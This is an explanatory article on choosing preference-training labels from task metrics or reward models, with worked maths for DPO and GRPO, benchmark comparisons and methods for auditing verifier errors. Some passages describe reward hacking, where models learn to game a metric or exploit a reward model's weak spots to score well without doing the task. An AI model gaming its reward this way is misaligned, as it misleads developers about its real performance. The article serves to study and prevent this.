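# Choosing preference training data with checkable task metrics, and the risk of optimising the metric too far

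## Background: preference pairs, task metrics and reward models

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this further training uses preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). Training on many such pairs is meant to make the model produce responses like the chosen ones more often.

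At first, paid workers or ordinary users supplied the labels by reading two responses and picking one. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a reward model instead, which is a neural network that has learned from earlier human or AI judgements to score any response. Some tasks allow a cheaper option called a task metric, a score that a program computes from a known answer, a reference text or a mechanical check. For example, a maths problem may have a known answer, and code can be run against tests. A task metric can label a pair without anyone reading either response.

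The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simple example. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer asks a model for the poem once with the letter rule and once without it. The first poem is labelled as the chosen response to the full prompt and the second as the rejected response, without anyone having to judge the poetry.

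### How a pair changes the model

Most training on pairs rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests between two items. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

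The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust the network until its scores make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

In the older procedure the reward model then guides a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the language model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The usual name for the model in training is the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the same objective as the older procedure:

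$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy from before this stage of training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised.

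This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training tries to make small on average over all pairs:

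$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_c - \beta\,\ell_r\big), \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$, with log-ratios $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$. A log-ratio is positive if the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less.

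If training has brought the chosen response in a pair to a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one to −3, the chosen response is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin (the quantity inside the brackets) is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

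The next adjustment from this pair is proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, even though the chosen response would be less probable than at the start. Lambert writes that in practice both responses commonly lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. A later method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, adds a term to the loss to keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

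The formula doesn't include the reason $y_c$ won, so whoever or whatever labels the pairs sets the goal of training. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the two responses are a bare "102" and a friendly, well-explained "112". An answer matcher would label the first as chosen, but a judge influenced by tone might choose the second. If the labels in the worked pair above were swapped, the margin would be −0.5, the loss would be 0.97, and the same algorithm would push the model in the opposite direction.

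The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. DPO gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert notes, apart from an adjustment for the policy's current probabilities. A pair whose rejected answer contains a small rounding error therefore counts as much as one whose rejected answer is nonsense.

The Bradley-Terry model also does not quite match mechanical labels, because it describes a judge who sometimes picks the weaker response, whereas an answer matcher returns the same verdict every time. No finite score margin gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss on such a pair never reaches zero. Training can always lower it a little by widening the margin, though the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

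### Three kinds of task metric

**Exact checks** return pass or fail, and the program that runs one is called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models, used exact checks on roughly 30,000 prompts. For two collections of maths problems, a program extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the known one. For instructions with a formal constraint, each type of constraint had its own small checking program. Unit tests are exact checks for code, and they run the model's program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers passes if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Exact checks take little compute and are consistent, but they don't measure anything else about the response, so a dreadful poem can still pass the letter rule.

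**Overlap metrics** compare the response with one or more reference texts. The best known is BLEU, which came out of machine translation:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\!\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

The term $p_n$ is the share of the response's runs of $n$ words that also occur in a reference, counting each run no more often than a reference contains it. The weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each. BP is a brevity penalty, without which a response of a few safe words could score very well. It equals 1 if the response is longer than the closest reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / response length), so an 80-word response to a 100-word reference loses about 22% of its score. ROUGE, a metric related to BLEU that comes from summarisation research, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the response.

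In one test, BLEU, a word-matching metric, matched users' preferences almost as often as a good reward model. For years, most researchers had thought word-matching far too crude for open-ended questions. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested it on about 900 prompts from a public site where users compare two models' responses, using references written by strong language models. With five references per prompt, BLEU gave the higher score to the response that the user preferred 74.2% of the time. The larger of two good reward models did so 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

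This result calls for some caution, because a rule that always picks the longer response reached 65.1%. It also depends on the references. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because two equivalent expressions can share few characters. An exact check is the obvious choice for those tasks, though an answer matcher still has to treat 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number.

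**Learned metrics** are neural networks that estimate quality. COMET, for example, is a family of machine translation metrics trained on human ratings of translations. Researchers treat COMET as an evaluation tool and reward models as a training tool, but Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that both do essentially the same job, which is to score the quality of text. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old COMET model with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a reward model benchmark, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

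Learned metrics and reward models also fail in the same way. Both can pick up spurious correlations, which are features that tend to accompany good text in the training data without making it good, and a policy can then learn to produce those features during training. For choosing training data, a learned metric is best treated as a narrowly specialised reward model. Sharing the name "metric" with an answer check does not make it as reliable.

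### Choosing pairs or supplying the reward

A metric can be used in training to select preference pairs or as a direct reward. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used the same maths verifier in both ways. For DPO, they sampled several responses to each problem, then randomly drew the chosen response from the correct ones and the rejected response from the incorrect ones. In their other runs, the verifier's pass or fail result was the reward. For everyday requests with no reference answer, they used a reward model's scores instead, either to pick the best and worst responses for a pair or as a direct reward.

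Using a checkable metric directly as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from *Tulu 3*, where the reward was 10 if a response passed the verifier and 0 if not, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. The same method can use other scores. Chang and colleagues replaced the verifier with BLEU, and a 7-billion-parameter model's average over four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 achieved with a reward model.

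Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the policy, scores them and uses the group's average score as the baseline. Training then makes responses that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. For example, if correct responses score 1, wrong ones score 0 and two out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct response then counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25, before any rescaling.

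The metric's mistakes can matter more when it is used as a direct reward than when it is used to choose preference pairs. With a fixed set of pairs, the metric scores existing responses once, so its errors are limited to those responses. Under RLVR, it scores new responses throughout training. If the policy produces a kind of response that the metric wrongly passes, the reward makes that kind of response more common, and it is then rewarded more often.

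### Target, overoptimisation and gaming

The target is what the developer wants from a response, and the metric is only a measurement of it. Suppose a call centre manager wants callers' problems solved (the target) and pays staff by how short their calls are (the metric). At first this helps, because staff cut the small talk and look up answers faster. Pressed further, they start to rush, and they solve fewer problems even as calls get shorter. This is overoptimisation, in which additional effort still improves the metric while performance on the target stalls or falls. If some staff hang up on callers to keep their calls short, they are gaming the metric, which means scoring well without doing the task. In machine learning, this is called reward hacking.

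Overoptimisation can happen without gaming, as the rushing staff show. Both kinds have occurred in language models. Gehrmann recounts that when researchers in the 2010s first used overlap metrics as rewards, models learned to produce text that contained the words that raised the score but was not fluent.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised model may still score well on new examples, because the problem is that the metric measures the target imperfectly. Scoring more examples with the same metric will therefore not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a held-out metric, meaning a measurement of the target that was not used to choose data, train the model or select which version to keep.

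Exact checks avoid these problems only to a degree. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, writes that most RLVR on maths and code uses no reward model because models are robust to overoptimisation in those domains. Yet *Tulu 3* reports overoptimisation with exact verifiers. With a weaker KL penalty in maths training, the policy drifted further from its starting point and its average score across the whole set of evaluations usually fell.

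## Deciding between a task metric and a learned reward model

If an exact check covers most of what a developer wants from a response, it is usually a better source of preference labels than a reward model, because it makes fewer mistakes and the developer can find and fix them. A reward model is better for requests with no answer key, such as advice or a short story, and for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. Overlap metrics such as BLEU fall between the two, since they work on many open-ended requests but need a good reference text for each prompt.

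| | Exact check | Overlap metric | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very high for the property it checks | Close to a good reward model on everyday requests, poor on maths | Moderate, and uneven between subjects |
| Coverage of the target | Only the property it checks | Facts, wording and layout that the reference shares | Broad, with weak spots |
| Cost per label | Almost nothing, once there is an answer key or test suite | Almost nothing, once there are references | One run of a neural network |
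| Ties | Common | Rare | Rare, but small gaps in score may mean nothing |
| Consistency | Same verdict every time | Same score every time, given the same references | Same score every time from one model, but different models disagree |
| Typical error | Passing a bad response that satisfies the check, or failing a good one in an unexpected format | Low scores for good responses in different words | High scores for long or confident responses, whether or not they are better |
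| Best suited to | Maths with a final answer, code with tests, format rules | Everyday requests with good references | Advice, explanations, style, creative writing, refusals |

### How often reward models pick the right response

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, put reward models through two tests, which they published as Preference Proxy Evaluations. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

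One test of reward models used questions that a program can mark, covering general knowledge, competition maths, graduate-level science, short Python programs and instructions with formal constraints. For each question, the researchers sampled 32 responses from the same language model and drew pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing would be right half the time. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct response in 69% of pairs on average, with 79% on maths but only 59% on science. Always picking the longer response was right in 46% of pairs overall and 31% on code, where the incorrect programs were evidently often longer. One reward model did worse than guessing on code, at 44%.

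If a developer used a reward model with 69% accuracy to build 1,000 training pairs from such responses, about 310 pairs would have the wrong answer as the chosen response.

An exact check would score 100% on this test, but only because exact checks supplied the answers. The checks can themselves be wrong, and the next section covers how often. Frick and colleagues guarded against one such mistake by dropping most questions on which fewer than 10% of the responses were correct. A model guessing at a multiple-choice question will sometimes reach the right letter through nonsensical reasoning, and a check on the letter alone would pass it.

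The other test used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two anonymous models. With ties excluded, Athene-RM-70B's choice matched the user's 66.6% of the time. Always choosing the longer response matched the user's choice 59.8% of the time, and five of the thirteen reward models did worse. An exact check could not be used here because there is no answer key for what users prefer.

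These percentages depend heavily on the pairs. Chang and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare BLEU with reward models, and they measured 76–78% agreement for a later version of a reward model that scored 56.6% here. Retraining may explain part of the gap, but Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong models whose responses are hard to tell apart, and the length rule also did better on Chang and colleagues' sample. A reward model's accuracy therefore means little without a simple baseline on the same pairs.

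### From labels to a trained model

Accurate labels are only useful if they lead to a better model. To test whether they do, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models score all 128,000 responses. For each reward model, they built a set of pairs by choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting one from a random place in the ranking, using the same place for all nine reward models. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

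The original model had an Arena score of 1178. Of the nine models trained with different reward models, five scored higher. The best scored 1216, a modest gain, since a 38-point lead on the site's scale means winning about 55% of the votes that are not ties. The other four scored slightly lower than the original, at 1172 to 1176, but the margin of error was about ten points either way, so they may not have changed.

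A reward model's agreement with human votes predicted these results better than its accuracy on the questions with known answers did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to correctness and human preference not always aligning. A user may well vote for a clear, friendly answer that contains a small mistake. When they adjusted the Arena scores for style, agreement with votes became a slightly weaker predictor, while accuracy on the questions with known answers predicted as well as before.

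With only nine models, the correlations are loose. The reward model OffsetBias agreed with users 59.1% of the time, less often than the length rule did, yet the model trained on its picks came fourth, with a score of 1200. On the questions with known answers, OffsetBias ranked second of the nine, behind Athene-RM-70B.

None of the experiment's nine runs used labels from an exact check, so we can't tell from it which source of labels is better. An exact check could probably have labelled only the 1,000 prompts, out of 8,000, that came from question sets with known answers. The other 7,000 were requests from ordinary users.

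For BLEU there is a direct comparison. Chang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the responses had the lowest BLEU scores before training. They did this once with BLEU as the reward and once with a reward model. They also trained the same models simply to imitate the references, for the same number of steps. These are the average scores over four instruction-following benchmarks:

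| Starting model | Before training | BLEU as reward | Reward model | Imitating the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

BLEU scored within two and a half points of the reward model, and slightly higher on Llama. But plain imitation did about as well as BLEU or better on all three, so good references probably account for much of the benefit of BLEU training.

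The choice of references also mattered far more than the choice between BLEU and a reward model. On a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, the 7B model reached 45.3 with the dataset's own references, about half of them written by people. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 34.6, barely above its starting score. Gemini's references were much longer, and a long reference contains many phrases that no response will match.

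Another language model graded all four benchmarks, which leaves open whether people would agree. Chang and colleagues had two people compare 120 pairs of responses from the two 7B models. One person judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. This is weak evidence, because both people were co-authors of the paper, ties counted in BLEU's favour, and the two often disagreed. Still, given these results, BLEU training is unlikely to have produced the kind of broken text that overlap metrics led to in the 2010s. An automatic fact-checking metric also rated the BLEU-trained model more accurate on two sets of questions and about equally accurate on a third.

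### Random mistakes and biased ones

Two label sources with the same accuracy can affect training very differently. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, whereas a consistent bias pushes the model the same way every time. Reward models are usually measured by ranking accuracy, the share of cases where the reward model gives the best response the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism of this measure. Relying on it means assuming that every disagreement with the true reward is harmful, but errors differ in how they affect training.

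The best-known bias in reward models is towards longer responses. When Frick and colleagues looked only at votes where the user had preferred the shorter response, Athene-RM-70B's agreement with users fell from 66.6% to 55.8%, and three other reward models fell below 40%. A model trained on labels from those three would probably learn to write longer answers than users want.

Giving a biased reward model more candidates can make its picks worse. On questions with known answers and responses from Claude 3 Haiku, one reward model's picks were correct 56.5% of the time at best, but only 46.2% of the time when it chose from all 32 responses. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong response with features that the reward model scores highly.

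Code offers a more direct test of biased labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models on labels from unit tests, then replaced some of those labels with an AI judge's. An AI judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict, so it does the job of a reward model without special training.

The researchers wanted to label single functions, the named blocks that make up a program. A test of the whole program gives the same "fail" to a program with one faulty function as to a program that is wrong throughout. Their procedure has four steps:

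1. A strong coding model rewrites a known correct solution as several small functions. The researchers keep the rewrite only if it still passes the original tests.
2. The same coding model proposes test inputs for each function. Running the correct version on those inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. The model in training receives the program with the body of every function removed, and fills them all in. It does this eight times.
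4. Each new function goes into the correct program in place of the original, while all the other functions stay as they were. If the tests for that function now fail, the fault must be in the new function.

Training combines these labels with a pass-or-fail label for the whole program. It uses a variant of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs.

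About 83% of the testable functions had at least one valid test. The researchers put small faults into correct functions, for example by reversing a comparison, and the tests caught 92.6% of the roughly 28,000 altered versions. In failing programs, they also replaced the functions that had failed their tests with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% when they replaced randomly chosen functions and 1.2% when they replaced functions that had passed.

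Some tests were still useless. One task was to decide whether a collection of shoes could be sorted into pairs, but the only test for the main function used an empty collection, so a wrong function passed.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, read each function along with its tests and predicted whether the function would pass. It was right for 73.2% of the 88,469 functions. It correctly identified 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed. Its wrong predictions were errors rather than differences of opinion, because the question was only whether each function would pass the given tests.

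The overall figure of 73.2% is also too high for the training data, which had roughly 2.5 passing functions for every failing one, while the sample had about equal numbers of each. At the training data's ratio, the same error rates would give about 64% agreement, and 56% of the judge's "fail" labels would be on functions that had passed.

The researchers trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with each kind of label and measured the share of problems it solved on several public sets of coding problems, including these three:

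| Labels used in training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.1% | 10.0% | 61.9% |
| Whole programs only | 11.5% | 11.6% | 62.4% |
| Whole programs, plus functions labelled by tests | 12.8% | 12.7% | 63.0% |
| Whole programs, plus functions labelled by the judge | 9.5% | 11.2% | 63.5% |

On the two harder sets, adding the judge's labels gave worse results than adding no function labels, and on BigCodeBench Hard the model ended up slightly below where it had started. But the differences are small. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the fall from 12.8% to 9.5% means 14 solved problems instead of 19, and Nechnech and colleagues give only one run with the judge's labels. On the easier MBPP+, those labels did no harm. The damage to the trained model is therefore less certain than the judge's bias, which the researchers measured on tens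 of thousands of functions.

A larger judge would probably predict test results better. But once the tests exist, a developer can simply run them.

### Cost and ties

Scoring time is rarely the deciding factor between a task metric and a reward model. Chang and colleagues timed a fast version of BLEU at 0.0008 seconds per response and an 8-billion-parameter reward model at 0.0393 seconds. At those speeds, scoring the 128,000 responses in the Chatbot Arena experiment one at a time would take under two minutes with BLEU and about 84 minutes with the reward model. Either is practical for most developers.

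Preparing to use a task metric takes more money and computing time than labelling with it. Chang and colleagues spent about $352 on having commercial models write several references for each of 50,000 prompts. Nechnech and colleagues used about 78 hours of GPU time to prepare the data for one model, but 67 of those hours produced rewritten solutions and tests that they could reuse for other models. The 78 hours average about 11 seconds for each of the roughly 25,000 function labels in that training set. Training a reward model requires a large collection of human or AI judgements, but a developer can often download one that somebody else has trained.

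Human labels cost more than extra responses, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, but a task metric or a reward model scores each response separately, so 16 scores are enough to compare them all.

But an exact check leaves many of those pairs tied, because it cannot separate two correct responses or two incorrect ones. If 5 of the 16 responses are correct, 55 of the 120 pairs have one correct and one incorrect response, and the remaining 65 are ties. If all 16 are correct, or none are, the prompt gives no preference pairs.

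A check can give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, defines a verifiable reward as a whole number from 0 to some maximum, so a check could count how many of ten tests a program passes. This count separates a program that passes nearly all the tests from one that fails most of them. It can't distinguish between two programs that pass all ten, even if one is much easier to read.

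A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so nearly every prompt gives a pair, but the difference in score may be meaningless. Gehrmann points out that benchmarks for reward models usually report only whether the best response got the top score. They do not show whether a large gap in score reflects a large gap in quality. The accuracy figures above also leave out pairs that users thought were equally good, because Frick and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both removed tied votes.

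### Are reward models and metrics the same thing?

Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, and that they are treated separately more because of the habits of two research communities than because of any real difference. In a sample of up to 300 papers per community per year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one community to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

Because of this separation, researchers sometimes overlook a good tool from the other field. The previous section gave an example from translation, and Gehrmann's test of whether language models can tell if a news summary is fully supported by the article is another. On 7,793 summaries that people had rated, an older model trained only for this question had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, compared with 0.50 for the best general-purpose language model. Two of the strongest language models agreed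 with each other on 89% of the summaries, although human raters agree with each other only 73% of the time. The two models were probably responding to the same features of the text, which were not always the features that mattered to people.

The argument is convincing for learned metrics such as COMET. It also fits BLEU fairly well, since BLEU estimates a response's quality from its resemblance to a good one. Researchers judge COMET, BLEU and reward models by how often they agree with people. Exact checks are different because correctness doesn't depend on what people prefer. For example, 17 × 6 is 102 even if every user on Chatbot Arena prefers a friendlier response that says 112.

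An exact check is different because passing it is part of the task. BLEU is also a fixed program that always gives the same result, but a response with a low BLEU score may be excellent. A function that returns the wrong value has failed to do what the developer asked, and a longer explanation or a more confident tone does not change what it returns. Mistakes in an exact check are also easier to correct than those in a reward model. If a check gives the wrong result, a developer can run the case again, find the bad test or rule and fix it. To remove a bias from a reward model, the developer usually has to collect new judgements and train it again.

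This advantage applies only to what the check covers. The test with the empty collection of shoes was exact, but passing it was almost no evidence that the function worked.

Gehrmann accepts part of this and notes that reward models are less central for problems with verifiable answers. The paper does not recommend replacing either tool with the other, even where they work in the same way. Its reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A held-out metric is needed for the same reason.

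### When a reward model is worth its errors

Most of what people ask of a language model has no exact check. For help with a letter of condolence, for example, a reward model that agrees with users two times out of three is much better than nothing. Reward models can also rank two correct answers by how clearly they explain the solution, and cover matters that depend on an organisation's own policies, such as which requests a model should refuse. Gehrmann points out that a reward model built for one organisation's policies would probably do badly on public reward model benchmarks, so a developer has to test it against that organisation's policies.

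A learned reward model that covers many dimensions of preference may not cover them all equally well. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models separately on six dimensions and found that they often struggle to capture several at once.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes preference tuning as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgement. Many tasks need both. For a maths problem, an answer matcher should decide which responses are correct. If explanation matters, a reward model can then choose the best-explained of those. A later section covers ways to combine the two signals in training.

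When code has no tests, it is usually worth creating them, but the method of Nechnech and colleagues needs a known correct solution to supply the expected outputs. Without one, a developer may have to write the expected outputs by hand or use a judge instead. A developer who uses a judge should measure how often it rejects working code.

For everyday questions with good references, BLEU is a reasonable choice, though imitating the references directly is simpler and did about as well in the experiments above. Without references, a reward model is the natural choice. Developers comparing reward models should look at each one's score on its weakest subject as well as its average. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores on its weakest subjects predicted the trained model's success better than its average score did. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a reward model's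 weakness in any one area.

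## Measuring the metric's errors before training

Before training on labels from a task metric, a developer can measure how often those labels are wrong. A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that it passes, and its false-negative rate is the share of good responses that it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that match maths answers mostly err by failing good responses, while unit tests mostly err by passing bad ones. Language models used as verifiers also tend to pass too many responses.

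### Sampling and labelling responses

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the model that will go into training.
2. Run the verifier on every response and record a pass, a fail or no verdict at all.
3. Draw some passes and some fails at random, hide the verdicts, and have people judge the responses. A slower, stricter check can do most of this work if someone inspects a sample of the cases where it disagrees with the verifier.
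4. Work out both error rates, first across all tasks and then for each task or type of task.

The responses should come from the model to be trained, because error rates depend on which model wrote them. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that, without an answer key, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Published error rates for a verifier are therefore only a rough guide.

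Even a careful audit leaves a lot of uncertainty if it is small. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a paper on command-line tasks in science, describes an audit in which two annotators judged 200 cases without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The verifier had passed 2 of 100 bad cases and failed 2 of 100 good ones. With 100 cases, an observed rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

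A check that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Experts who checked 209 computer-generated maths problems for *VeRA* (2026) found nothing wrong, which puts the true error rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But many of the problems were variants of the same original and shared the program that computed the answer, so one bug could have affected several. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%.

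A verifier's errors are also correlated across responses to the same prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined about 25,000 groups of eight responses from a small language model to maths problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group. The usual correction from survey statistics divides the eight responses by 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so they carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is, but someone who can label 800 responses will still learn more about the average error rate from one response to each of 800 prompts than from eight responses to each of 100 prompts.

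A stricter check is most useful for estimating error rates on single tasks, because this takes many responses per prompt, usually too many to label by hand.

### Why hard prompts give the worst labels

The share of training pairs that come out wrong depends on the model's success rate as well as the verifier's error rates. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 2%. Out of 1,000 responses, 200 are correct, and 196 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong, and 80 of those pass. If the developer picks chosen responses at random from the 276 that pass, about 29% of the chosen responses will be wrong.

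If the model instead answers 80% of the questions correctly, 784 correct responses and 20 wrong ones pass, so only 2.5% of the chosen responses are wrong. In general, with success rate $p$, false-positive rate $f$ and false-negative rate $n$:

$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + p(1-n)}$$

The table uses the same two error rates throughout:

| Responses that are correct | Responses that pass | Chosen responses that are wrong | Rejected responses that are correct |
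|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 9% | 2% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 2.5% | 8% |

Chosen responses are therefore wrong most often on hard prompts, which are often the prompts a developer most wants to train on. Even with the good verifier in the audit of science tasks, which has 2% errors in each direction, 28% of chosen responses would be wrong at a success rate of 5%.

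A developer sees only the pass rate but can estimate the success rate from it, since $p$ equals the pass rate minus $f$, divided by $1 - f - n$. If 12% of the responses to a prompt pass, the estimated success rate is (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.88, or about 2%, and roughly four out of five passes are false. A pass rate close to the false-positive rate is a reason to drop the prompt or check its passes by hand.

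Taking one pair from each prompt, as is common, gives hard prompts more influence. Suppose the success rate is 20% on half the prompts and 80% on the other half. Of all passing responses, 9% are wrong. With one pair per prompt, almost 16% of the chosen responses are wrong, because each hard prompt supplies as many pairs as each easy one.

False negatives do the most harm on easy prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that failed 10.4% of the correct answers on a standard set of maths problems. It passed no wrong answers, so every chosen response is correct. But if the model solves 80% of the problems, 29% of the rejected responses are correct too, compared with 2.5% if it solves 20%.

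Few of these bad pairs are reversed, with a wrong response chosen over a correct one. In 1,000 pairs from the first example, about 706 have a correct chosen response and a wrong rejected one, about 288 have two wrong responses, 4 have two correct ones, and 2 are reversed. So the typical bad pair teaches the model to prefer a wrong answer that passes the check to a wrong answer that fails it.

### Matching equivalent answers in maths

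*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests how well answer matchers recognise equivalent answers, without hand labelling. The method rewrites a known answer in a way that can't change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. If the matcher rejects the rewritten answer, that is certainly a false negative. To test for false positives, the method changes the answer's meaning, for example by adding 1, and checks whether the matcher still accepts it.

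Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 answers and ran four widely used matchers on the results, scoring each matcher only on the formats it was meant to handle. The matchers' acceptance rates for equivalent answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the matchers were the same software library with different settings, and these two disagreed on half of the pairs.

With the library's default settings, 93% of the failures came from spacing and punctuation rather than mathematics. The matcher would accept an expression but reject the same expression with a full stop after it. A developer can fix most of these failures by cleaning up the text before comparing it.

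One matcher had a more dangerous fault. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, a sensible allowance for rounding. As a result, it accepted every off-by-one answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its average false-positive rate on off-by-one answers was 16%, which was not the actual rate for either group.

The same matcher returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers because it could not parse them, but it judged the rest correctly. If a developer counts a missing verdict as a fail, those correct responses become rejected ones. Excluding them loses some data but adds no wrong labels.

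Models don't produce every rewriting equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for real responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers reject between 7% and 14% of a model's correct maths answers on average. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they reject 42% to 65% of correct ones.

Xin's study of response groups also included 5,556 responses with human labels. Exact text matching agreed with the human labels on 76% of them. A matcher that ignored spacing and notation agreed on 90%, and one that compared numerical values agreed on 98% but could judge only 31% of the responses. The sample deliberately included many unusual answers and disagreements, so the overall rates would differ in practice, and the breakdown by answer type is more useful. On answers with a unit attached, exact matching was right 60% of the time and the numerical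 matcher every time, but on answers ending in a full stop, exact matching did better. It can therefore be worth using a different matcher for each type of answer.

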